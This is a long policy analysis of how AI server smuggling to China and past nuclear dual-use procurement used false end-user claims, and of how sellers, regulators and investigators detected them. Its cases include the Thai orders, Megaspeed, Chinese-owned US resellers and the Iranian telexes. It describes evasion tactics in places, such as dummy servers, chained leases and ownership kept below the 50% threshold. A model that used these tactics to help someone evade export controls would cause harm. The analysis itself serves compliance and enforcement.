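A fraud of this size needs many helpers. If each of the 100 people in Sun's staging plan had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there was a 63% chance that at least one would. A reward that doubled each person's chance would raise the 63% to 87%. But most of them may have thought they were just moving boxes. If only ten understood the scheme, the same reward would raise the chance of a report from about 10% to 18%.

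In March 2025 a Company-1 executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw offered reassurance and kept asking about orders. An executive in that position has a lot to lose by speaking up and may also fear prosecution.

A reward programme at BIS could change that calculation. Senators Rounds and Warner introduced a bill to create one, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025. They modelled it on the securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. At those rates, a $100 million fine would earn an informant $10 million to $30 million, far more than the commission in the example above.

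But such a reward depends on someone paying a fine, and there may be little to share if the government treats the server maker as a victim and the smugglers have hidden their money. A fixed minimum payment for information that stops a shipment would give employees a reason to report before the servers leave, while BIS can still seize them.

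## Orders that sellers questioned or refused

Some false orders fail before anything ships. Prosecutors in Atlanta charged three people over two such orders, days after prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the Supermicro indictment. The Atlanta court papers show what each company noticed. The best-documented older case, which involved switches that can detonate nuclear weapons, is weaker evidence that sellers can detect lies than it first appears.

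### The Thai orders

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes Zheng as the operator of a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics, Kelly as a New York consultant and English as the head of a Georgia IT equipment distributor. The charges are unproved.

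In June 2023 Kelly wrote in a group chat that "they" needed more details about English's company, customers and revenue. English answered, "I fake these weeks ago."

In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian server maker, supposedly for a Thai company. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certification that the servers were not going there. CRN found a smaller purchase order in the court papers, dated 29 December, for 232 servers at $61.8 million, which may have been an instalment or a revision of the October order. In January 2024 English paid the server maker more than $20 million, about 12% of the October price or a third of the December one.

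That month, English asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The server maker replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was based in China and that US companies could not sell to businesses headquartered there. It also said it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients.

In early February the chipmaker, almost certainly Nvidia, also reviewed the order. Its staff tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. According to CRN, their suspicions led the server maker to put the order on hold and refund the money.

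English returned to the same server maker in April with a second Thai company and another signed end-user statement. The Justice Department says the order was for 500 servers, but CRN says it was for 500 chips, which would fill only about 63 servers. This order also failed, though prosecutors do not explain why. The server maker already had good reason to remember English, so changing the name of the Thai company would not have hidden much.

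### What each company noticed

The server maker noticed that the wrong people were in the conversation, but only because English had made the mistake of copying them in. If English had copied in an invented Thai manager instead, the server maker would have had a signed certification, a large payment and no odd email to question. The compliance review it had already planned might still have found something else wrong.

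The chip maker checked the central claim, that a company in Thailand would use the servers, but prosecutors do not describe how. The chip maker was one step further from the buyer than the server maker, so it would usually know less, but it had not taken English's money. English described the chips in the group chat as "like gold", so the chip maker could presumably have sold them to someone else. The server maker had to return more than $20 million and give up its profit on the order. A seller would find it easier to refuse an order if it verified the end user before accepting a deposit.

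Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its due diligence "works well". It did work on these orders, but the buyers were careless. A year later, Lenovo accepted a similar order that Hao Global placed on behalf of an AI company in Thailand, and BIS had to stop it.

CRN infers from the server's model number that Supermicro probably made it. If so, Supermicro questioned English's order in January 2024, yet its own managers allegedly helped another buyer send servers to China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not allege that English had an accomplice inside the server maker.

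In early 2024 BIS separately received an anonymous tip that English's company was trying to send the server maker's products to China. The tip included screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others. The arrests came two years later, after officers detained Kelly's phone at Newark airport and found the group chat.

### Spark gaps for a hospital

In 2003 Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, set out to buy triggered spark gaps for Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad. Triggered spark gaps are very fast electrical switches. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. The United States allowed their export to South Africa but required a licence for Pakistan.

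The US Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) describes how Karni first approached the French sales representative of PerkinElmer, the American manufacturer. The representative quoted a price, but said the switches required an export licence and Karni would have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni initially gave up. It is surprising that the request had any effect, since a dishonest buyer can easily sign such a form.

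Khan changed Karni's mind, and Karni turned to Giza Technologies, a New Jersey broker, which ordered 200 spark gaps from PerkinElmer. The manufacturer had earlier received an enquiry from Cape Town, but this order came from an American company.

The shipping documents described the switches as electrical equipment for a hospital in Soweto. Experts cited in Fox News' *Arrest Ties Pakistan to Nuke Black Market* said that even the largest hospital would need only about half a dozen, so 200 would have supplied more than 30 such hospitals. Lloyd Thompson said in PBS's *Underground Market* that the switches had never arrived at the hospital and "sure as hell are not wanted here".

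One call to the hospital would probably have exposed the lie, and the quantity ordered was also a clue, but the published accounts do not say that anyone made that call or noticed the quantity in time. The investigation began in July 2003, when an anonymous source in South Africa sent American agents copies of Karni's emails and details of the shipments. Fabricius, Meyer and Schmidt report that the scheme came to light by chance, when Karni's bosses at another company, Eagle Technology, discovered that he was doing business on the side. PerkinElmer joined the investigation after the agents approached it.

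Calling the stated end user to check an order works only if that end user is independent of the buyer. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks* reports that when the shipper asked who the end user was, Karni invented a contact named Lamar de Wet at a front company called Mask Technology. The company's only employee was Karni's assistant, who told a caller that de Wet was "away on business".

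The agents still learned much more about the route and the people on it because PerkinElmer helped them than they would have if it had refused the order. At their request, the company disabled the first 66 spark gaps, and in October the agents tracked them from the United States to Cape Town and on to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. Searches in New Jersey and Cape Town followed in December. Karni pleaded guilty in 2004 and received 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the government.

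A server maker could also report a suspicious order and ship it under BIS's supervision. If the servers were disabled, though, the buyer might soon find out. In the New Jersey relabelling case, the people waiting for the chips sent a team of six to inspect them.

### Vacuum pumps, gauges and valves

Makers of industrial equipment faced the dual-use problem decades before the AI chip controls. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had used ordinary oil diffusion pumps in its uranium enrichment machines. Arms Control Wonk's *Detecting & Thwarting Proliferation Networks* (2007) names the German company Leybold among the many suppliers of such pumps, and says the suppliers either believed the pumps were for the oil industry or did not care.

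*Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) describes how Leybold changed its approach in the early 1990s and adopted internal controls stricter than Germany's newly tightened export laws. This is good evidence that a supplier can take the problem seriously, but it does not establish how many false orders the new system caught.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, describes a "detection hub" at another manufacturer, whose export control office collected suspicious enquiries from its many subsidiaries and sales agents. When trading companies in Dubai and Pakistan asked for vacuum equipment, the office suspected that it was for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and ignored the enquiries. A sales agent who received one of these enquiries might have seen nothing unusual, but the central office could compare it with the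 others.

Project Alpha, a government-funded research project at King's College London that ran from 2011 to 2020, collected similar cases from companies. King's College London's *Case Study* (2014) describes a British maker of fluid control products, which it calls Company C. A middleman asked the company for a product for a civil nuclear plant in China. Such plants usually bought directly or through a state procurement organisation, so the company was suspicious of the middleman. It made some checks, but was still not satisfied and refused the order.

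Months later, a Company C representative visited the same plant on a sales trip and met the middleman, who introduced himself as "Tiger". Paperwork there indicated that the plant had installed one of the company's products in the place described in the original enquiry. The representative noted the product number and traced the sale to a British stockist, which had sold the item to a UK-based agent acting for the Chinese buyer. The stockist had not realised that the sale might need an export licence. This version of the product was designed for the oil and gas industry and was not certified for that role in a nuclear plant.

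The middleman had apparently told the truth about where the product was going. Company C had good reason to refuse an order it could not verify, but counting refusals as detected lies would include this one.

A sales manager in Shanghai diverted pressure gauges made by MKS Instruments. According to IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, some of them turned up in Iran's centrifuge programme. MKS responded with a "Controlled Delivery" model, which King's College London's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014) also calls the Direct Factory Shipment Program. Shipping directly from the factory gives a distributor fewer chances to redirect the goods, although the customer can still move them after they arrive.

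### Conditions that made detection possible

In the cases where a company stopped an order, someone checked the buyer's story against a fact the buyer did not control. English could sign a certification but could not make the Thai end user pass the chip maker's check. The middleman could not change how Chinese nuclear plants normally bought equipment. Suppliers of AI servers could similarly check the site's power supply.

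It also helped that someone other than the original salesperson reviewed the order. The chip maker reviewed the order for English's servers, and the export control office reviewed the one for the vacuum equipment. These reviewers were further from the customer but had less reason to want the sale to go through.

Both kinds of check take time. English's first order was open for about four months before the chip maker reviewed and stopped it, and the agents in the Karni case had from July to October to prepare the disabled switches. A distributor that ships from stock may have only a day or two to check, and it is less likely to call the end user if the buyer insists on speed.

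### Why few refusals become public

A seller that turns down an order has little reason to announce it. The buyer may be honest, and publicity could bring a lawsuit or embarrass a partner. BIS's know-your-customer guidance lets a seller with unresolved doubts drop the sale without reporting it. Company C described its experience to researchers who withheld its name, and English's orders became public only because prosecutors brought charges. Refusals to sell to large customers, such as Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, are more likely to attract attention.

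The Institute for Science and International Security's *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* notes that some firms have tipped off their governments about suspicious exports. Such tips usually stay confidential, so court records contain many more orders that sellers filled than orders they refused. Sellers therefore probably detect more false orders than the smuggling cases suggest. No one can say how many more, because even the sellers often do not learn whether a refused buyer was lying.

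### Where the refused buyers went

Most of these buyers tried again, which is consistent with the earlier argument about repeated attempts. Karni went from the French representative to the New Jersey broker, and the Chinese plant got its part from a stockist. The trading companies kept looking for equipment in 2007 and 2008. English came back with another Thai company, and in March 2024 Kelly drafted a message inviting new partners to find customers or act as a "pass through" for buyers in China. There is no public evidence that the three obtained the servers.

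Other buyers apparently still got servers to China. Prosecutors say Earthmade was sending them there in 2023 and 2024, when English's orders were failing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that in May and June 2025 a Chinese company, Sharetronic, sold 276 servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. They were the same Supermicro model that appears on English's purchase order, though nothing connects them to English.

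Refusals can still limit how much a buyer gets. Before the spark gaps, Karni bought oscilloscopes for Khan that were also useful in nuclear weapons work. The Christian Science Monitor reports that a New York company sent him one but balked at an order for 36 more after he told it to keep quiet about the end user. He found two elsewhere, for a total of three. A similar shortfall would matter a lot to someone trying to build a large AI cluster.

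Karni and the Chinese plant also went through new intermediaries to reach the same manufacturers. PerkinElmer's French representative had dealt with Karni weeks before Giza ordered the same kind of switch, and the stockist was selling Company C's own products. A manufacturer that collected enquiries from all its agents and distributors might have connected the two attempts. Nvidia could do this for AI chips if server makers and resellers told it who their buyers were and which orders they had refused. It would still miss a sale from a distributor's existing stock unless the distributor reported the buyer before shipping.

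## Real data centres with disputed owners or users

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, would have been harder to catch than English's Thai companies. It had offices in Malaysia and data centres that inspectors could walk through, and a seller who called to confirm an order would have reached a real customer. The dispute is about who controls the company, who uses its chips and whether all the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

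### Megaspeed's record

According to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. In 2024, under then chief executive Alice Huang, Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the next year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports estimates that its purchases since 2023 total $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion and include more than 136,000 chips. If these were all H100s, their servers would need about 170 megawatts.

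The main dates come from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), and from *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

- **2024:** The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed.
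- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies, over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June, BIS inspected Megaspeed with the company's consent. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.
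- **February 2026:** Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company.
- **23 November 2026:** BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

Nvidia's halt may not have ended Megaspeed's purchases. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) dates the $4.8 billion to the past two years, which include 17 months after the halt. The American departments have not said how much of it came before the halt. According to APH Networks, Megaspeed bought its hardware through Aivres, a Californian server maker, rather than directly from Nvidia. A "no sell" list at Nvidia therefore works only if the server makers follow it too.

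The two governments were slow to combine what they knew. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the BIS inspection, four months into Singapore's own investigation. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, so the police needed records from other countries to learn whether the servers had since left Malaysia. Singapore complains that Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI have produced little. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people. A server maker has even less chance than the police of tracking its products across these borders, unless the buyer agrees to let it.

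In adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say a diversion occurred. A supplier now needs a licence to send these companies any goods covered by the export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have.

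### Megaspeed's denial and Nvidia's testimony

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. On 12 November the company announced that it had hired a US law firm to carry out a full inventory of its chips. The inventory will be much more informative if the law firm starts from Nvidia's sales records than if it only counts the servers on site. Suppose that 5% of Megaspeed's servers were missing. If the law firm picked 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those machines, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that Megaspeed could not produce. A count of the servers on site could miss the gap entirely if dummies stood in for the missing ones, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case.

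Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and no relation to Alice Huang, testified at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing on 3 December 2026. When Senator Mike Rounds asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang answered that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

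If those inspections led to the halt, Nvidia detected a problem that it could not have found on an order form. But the halt came within weeks of the government's request for records, which would have alarmed any supplier. Nvidia may have had both reasons, and the public record does not show which came first. The case is therefore weak evidence that a supplier can spot a doubtful customer without the government's help.

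Honest cloud companies keep visitors away from their tenants' machines, so an operator's reluctance to open one doesn't prove diversion. Suppose that half of the operators that had diverted chips would steer inspectors away from some machines, and that 10% of honest operators would. If a customer already had a 20% chance of having diverted chips, this behaviour would raise it to 56%, which is a good reason to stop selling to that customer but far too low to convict anyone.

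Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public through Nvidia's earlier assurances that it had seen no evidence of chips being diverted to China. Huang denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. He also told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

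These answers are about what Nvidia believed, which matters for its legal position but is weak evidence of where the chips are. A company that has not seen inside some of the boxes can truthfully say it has no evidence of diversion, even if it also has no evidence that those boxes contain what they should. If Nvidia repeated its earlier assurance after June 2025 without mentioning the boxes, it left out a fact that investors and officials would have wanted to know.

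### Criticism of the delay

Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pushed for action against Megaspeed, wants the Commerce Department to explain why the listing took so long when the Departments of State, Treasury and War supported it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "commerce has the pen". According to Stanciuc, Axios reported that at a White House meeting Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the delay, but the Commerce Department denies that he did.

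EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that senior House Democrats have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They set a 1 December deadline for the records. The departments' joint statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by the end of June 2025, but other suppliers, such as server makers, would not have found the company on the Entity List for another 17 months. The government could have had good reason to wait, since a listing might have warned a suspect during a criminal investigation, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation because BIS had inspected it and interviewed its chief executive in 2025.

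Jensen Huang has also acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who runs Megaspeed. Compliance staff may find it difficult to reject a customer run by someone with a personal tie to their chief executive. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information, but Nvidia's staff could still have struggled to judge Megaspeed independently. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected a sale, and Nvidia says its board is reviewing related issues. A company could require executives to disclose personal ties to customers and leave decisions about those customers to directors who have none.

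### What remains unproved

Authorities have not established that Megaspeed violated export controls. The accusation against it also combines several questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What is public | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did all the chips stay? | Nvidia felt unwelcome near some boxes; Singapore is still investigating | Serial numbers at the sites, matched against sales records |
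| Who used them? | News reports that Megaspeed served Alibaba | Contracts, account records and payments |
| Who controls the company? | 7Road created it; BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias | Shareholder agreements, loans and the power to appoint directors |

The law treats each answer differently. Moving the chips to China without a licence would be a violation. Renting them to a Chinese customer from Malaysia was generally legal before November 2026. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, the exporter would have needed a licence to supply it in Malaysia, even if every chip stayed there and served only local customers. The alias does not establish whether the parent was in China, because it could be a former name that the company kept in some records after a change of owner.

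A recent discovery in China may help with the first question. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports on racks of restricted servers in a Chinese data centre, linked to a $14 million loan and to Alice Huang. Racks like these could have reached China through many buyers, so their presence does not show that they came from Megaspeed. Nvidia and the server maker could find out if someone gave them the serial numbers.

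Records about Aperia Cloud Services, another Singapore partner of Nvidia, have a similar gap. Aperia bought Dell servers that Chinese government filings later linked to an AI company in Shanghai, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company acquired them. The servers contained H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could sell there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so whether the transfer was legal may depend on its date as well as its route.

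### Users in another country

A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet without the chips leaving the data centre. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta this way. Tom's Hardware describes the arrangement, which the Wall Street Journal had uncovered. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, and an Indonesian company operated them and rented the computing to INF Tech. Lawyers said this was legal. Some headlines nevertheless described the chips as having reached China.

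An inspector in Jakarta could have found all 32 racks in place and running, with the right serial numbers. The end-user statement could also have been accurate if it named the Indonesian company, which did possess the machines. To learn about INF Tech, a seller would have had to ask who was going to rent the machines. The cluster has about seven times the capacity at which the November 2026 rule now requires a licence for Chinese customers.

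This kind of business was well known before the rule changed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes how some Chinese companies built large data centres in Southeast Asia in "a legal gray area", while others smuggled chips. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, provided AI cloud services to Alibaba. Before November, neither had a strong reason to hide an ordinary rental contract from American officials. Now they do, so hidden users are likely to become more common than in the cases on record.

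Sellers can ask to see the rental contracts for a new data centre. A lender that finances hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers will usually want to know who has agreed to rent them, so the seller could ask for the same agreement. The seller should ask more questions if the data centre has no customers and no explanation for its financing. But the first tenant can rent its capacity to a second, which may be the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shanghai. Each contract would be genuine, and the seller would probably see only the first.

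After the new rule, companies put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of B300s, according to a CNBC report cited in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026). Sellers had apparently intended the chips for data centres with Chinese users. The sales are indirect evidence of such users, since data centres counting on local customers would have had less reason to give up the chips. But some honest operators may also have sold to avoid waiting for a licence, so it is unclear from the sales how many users were Chinese.

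### Chinese-owned buyers in California

The November rule exempts some buyers with an American parent, so it is important to know who owns a company in California. Josh Boswell's investigation for CBS News, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026), found that Chinese companies owned at least two of Nvidia's customers there. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, did the analysis at CBS's request.

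RiCloud AI, a San Jose company with Nvidia's "preferred partner" status, turned out to be a unit of Yuxing InfoTech in Shenzhen. The investigators also noted that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military, but that is weak evidence of how the company uses its servers.

RiCloud agreed to lease $120 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. The deal is worth nearly 200 times that profit. The company could have found outside investors and decided to enter the computing business, but anyone supplying the machines should ask who is paying and who will use them. Nvidia might not see the lease, because it had already sold to RiCloud.

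The second company is Aivres, which also appears in the Megaspeed and INF Tech cases. It used the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until BIS added Inspur group companies to the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself was not on the list, and it holds Nvidia's highest partner status. Kommersant reports, again citing The New York Times, that Aivres exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026.

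AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing. There is also no public evidence that either company lied to Nvidia about its owners. An outside nonprofit could establish the ownership without access to Nvidia's files, so Nvidia presumably could have too. These sales may therefore show what a supplier will accept when the law allows it, rather than what it fails to detect.

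CBS also looked at Topmost, a company with reported links to a California businessman charged with smuggling chips. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. In October 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". It did not publicly name the client. If the statement is accurate, a server maker became suspicious of a customer and reported it, which outsiders rarely hear about.

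### How investigators trace owners

Tracing ownership usually begins with a company's registration papers, which may name its shareholders or at least its directors. If a shareholder is another company, the investigator looks up that company too, and continues until they reach a person or a government, or can find no further records. The parent company's accounts can also help, because publicly traded companies normally name their main subsidiaries.

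An outsider could trace the renaming of Inspur's American unit through company filings. Asia Times reports that Inspur's listed electronics company called its American distribution unit Inspur Systems in an earlier filing and Aivres Systems in its August 2023 report, when it still owned the whole unit. Asia Times also quotes an observer who says that Aivres is no longer a subsidiary, whereas Deutscher still calls it one. PC Gamer mentions a one-third stake in Aivres's parent company, and Tom's Hardware names Inspur as the reported part-owner. A seller could get a different answer about who owns Aivres depending on which year's documents it read.

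Purchase records can reveal connections that ownership records leave out. For an earlier New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that contain them. Some of the buyers were on the Entity List, and others were large Chinese universities or laboratories with state ties. C4ADS also used trade data to find companies likely to be involved in supplying them. Searching procurement records works best for public bodies that announce their purchases. Private cloud companies don't have to publish theirs, and a Chinese agency that knows foreign researchers are reading its notices can stop naming the chips.

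The search for a company's owner often stops at a private shareholder, who may be a stand-in or be protected by a secrecy law. American companies are no easier to trace, because most US states do not publish owners' names, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to a confidential federal database. A lender or a dominant customer can also control a company without owning any of it. If a Chinese developer rents all of a data centre's capacity and finances its servers, even an accurate shareholder register may be almost useless for identifying who controls the data centre.

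### The 50% rule

Even with a complete ownership chart, a seller can't tell whether restrictions apply to a buyer unless the law sets an ownership threshold. Before September 2025, the Entity List generally covered only the organisations it named, not their legally separate subsidiaries. BIS then issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Holdings by several listed parties are added together, so two stakes of 25% would be enough.

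The rule also applies through intermediate companies, one link at a time. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a buyer. The listed company's share of the buyer is only 25%, but the rule covers the buyer because each link reaches 50%. If the listed company instead owned 49% of the holding company, which owned all of the buyer, its share of the buyer would be 49%, but the rule would not apply. A minority stake is still a red flag, but a buyer that knows the threshold can arrange its ownership to stay below it.

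BIS suspended the rule for one year, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after a trade truce between the United States and China. The rule is back in force unless BIS has extended the suspension. Under the rule, a seller may be liable for supplying a listed company's subsidiary even if it has never heard of the subsidiary.

The rule would do little about Aivres in either case. A one-third stake is below the threshold, and a sale from Nvidia to a company in California is not an export. RiCloud's parent is in Shenzhen, but CBS did not report a listed owner. On 12 November 2026, a group of senators wrote to the Commerce Department, urging it to address gaps involving American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Until it does, a supplier can correctly identify the owner of such a buyer and still complete the sale.

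## False claims of research and civilian use

A university is easier to identify than a cloud company with an owner in Shenzhen because its address and staff are usually public. It also has an obvious reason to buy unusual equipment, so a buyer that suppliers would otherwise refuse may order in its name. The university may also be the real user but have a different purpose from the one it declared.

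### Orders in Sharif University's name

The best archive of such orders is a set of about 1,600 telexes, typed messages that companies exchanged before email. They record purchases in the late 1980s and early 1990s by the Physics Research Center, an Iranian institute with military contracts. Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)* gives the centre's official purpose as preparing for casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security published a series of studies of the telexes. Albright and Brannan argue in *The Physics Research Center Telexes* that the centre ran a secret military nuclear programme and bought goods for it in the name of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran.

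The centre's head, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, was also a professor at Sharif. *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (Porter, 2014) describes four of the orders that alarmed Western intelligence agencies and the explanations Iran later gave.

| Order | Possible nuclear use | Iran's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-vacuum equipment | Uranium enrichment | Student experiments with thin coatings |
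| Ring magnets | Parts for enrichment centrifuges | Student experiments on electromagnetism |
| Balancing machine | Balancing centrifuge rotors | Work in the mechanical engineering department |
| 45 cylinders of fluorine | Making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | Research on the chemical stability of polymer containers |

In 1991, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Sharif and later Iran's foreign minister, signed a written guarantee to one European supplier that the goods were for teaching, demonstrations or student research, and not for military use. Shahmoradi handled the purchases. Iran's UN mission denied that Salehi had ever been involved in anything illicit, according to a Reuters report in Israel Hayom.

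The same supplier turned down another request, sent from Sharif's telex number, that did not mention the Physics Research Center. The university had apparently stated or implied that it wanted "components for nuclear research and uranium enrichment", and the supplier replied that it could not quote a price for fear of breaking export laws. This refusal is weak evidence that suppliers can detect a false claim, because the buyer had practically told the truth.

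The British fluorine supplier seems to have been slow to answer. A Washington Post article reposted in Little Green Footballs' *Formerly Secret Telexes Offer Window Into Iran’s Nuclear Deceit* describes months of telexes from Sharif's purchasing department asking when the cylinders would arrive.

A civilian company's name could disguise a purchase as well as a university's could. *Telexes*, by Albright and Brannan, describes a German firm's April 1991 quote for several thousand kilograms of ceramic balls, which chemical plants use to speed up reactions. The firm sent the quote to Sharif University's telex number but addressed it to Kala Naft, an oil industry company that may not have known about the order. Eleven days later, the firm was writing to the purchasing department of the Physics Research Center. Ceramic balls are useful in both oil refining and uranium conversion, so the goods alone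 could not show whether the order was civilian. The supplier could have asked why one order involved a university, an oil company and a physics institute, but instead it asked for an extension of the letter of credit, the bank's promise to pay.

Payment and delivery revealed more about the real user than the orders did. Sharif's purchasing department usually approached suppliers first, and the Physics Research Center took over when payment was due. When the supplier with Salehi's guarantee had trouble collecting its money, the Frankfurt branch of Iran's Bank Sepah sent its questions to the centre rather than the university. The courier DHL could not deliver two packages of documents to Shahmoradi at Sharif. As in the AI smuggling cases, companies other than the sellers saw these clues.

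The clearest false claim concerned American equipment that investigators traced in 2004 to the centre's headquarters in north Tehran. According to Albright and Brannan, Iran had told the supplier that Sharif would be the end user. They discuss this equipment in a study of whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person. An institute preparing for nuclear casualties would have a use for such counters, so Iran may have told the truth about what the equipment was for.

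### Iran's explanation

Porter argues that intelligence analysts made a basic error when they saw nuclear-related goods and a military institute's telex number and concluded that the military wanted the goods. In 2007 and 2008, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that several university departments had asked Shahmoradi to help them buy equipment. Iran gave the agency manuals for the student experiments, requests for funding, internal letters and an invoice. Inspectors found the balancing machine in the mechanical engineering department.

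This is better evidence than a signed guarantee, because Iran would have had to forge several kinds of document that agreed with each other. But Porter overstates the result. Porter applies the IAEA's phrase "no longer outstanding" to the purchases, when the IAEA used it for a separate question about uranium contamination. On the purchases, the IAEA concluded only that Iran's answers were not inconsistent with the stated uses. The balancing machine's location in 2008 also does not show where it was in the early 1990s.

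The IAEA's later *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) cites information that work supporting a possible weapons programme began in the centre's departments in the late 1980s. It also describes purchases, mostly for producing nuclear fuel, through companies that disguised the final user. Iran denied having a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive, but the IAEA assessed that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work before the end of 2003.

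Both accounts could be partly true. Shahmoradi could have used the same purchasing department to buy magnets for students and other goods for the centre. In *Concentric Circles*, Stein (2014) acknowledges that the physics department may have wanted some of the equipment. Stein also explains that a secret programme would have turned to Sharif because it was the only Iranian university whose core physics staff had stayed after the 1979 revolution. The same staff who made Sharif useful to the military would have reassured a supplier that checked the university.

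### Comparing the goods with the claim

A supplier of specialised goods can compare their specification and quantity with the declared use. The 200 spark gaps supposedly bound for a Soweto hospital did not match that use, because a large hospital needs about six.

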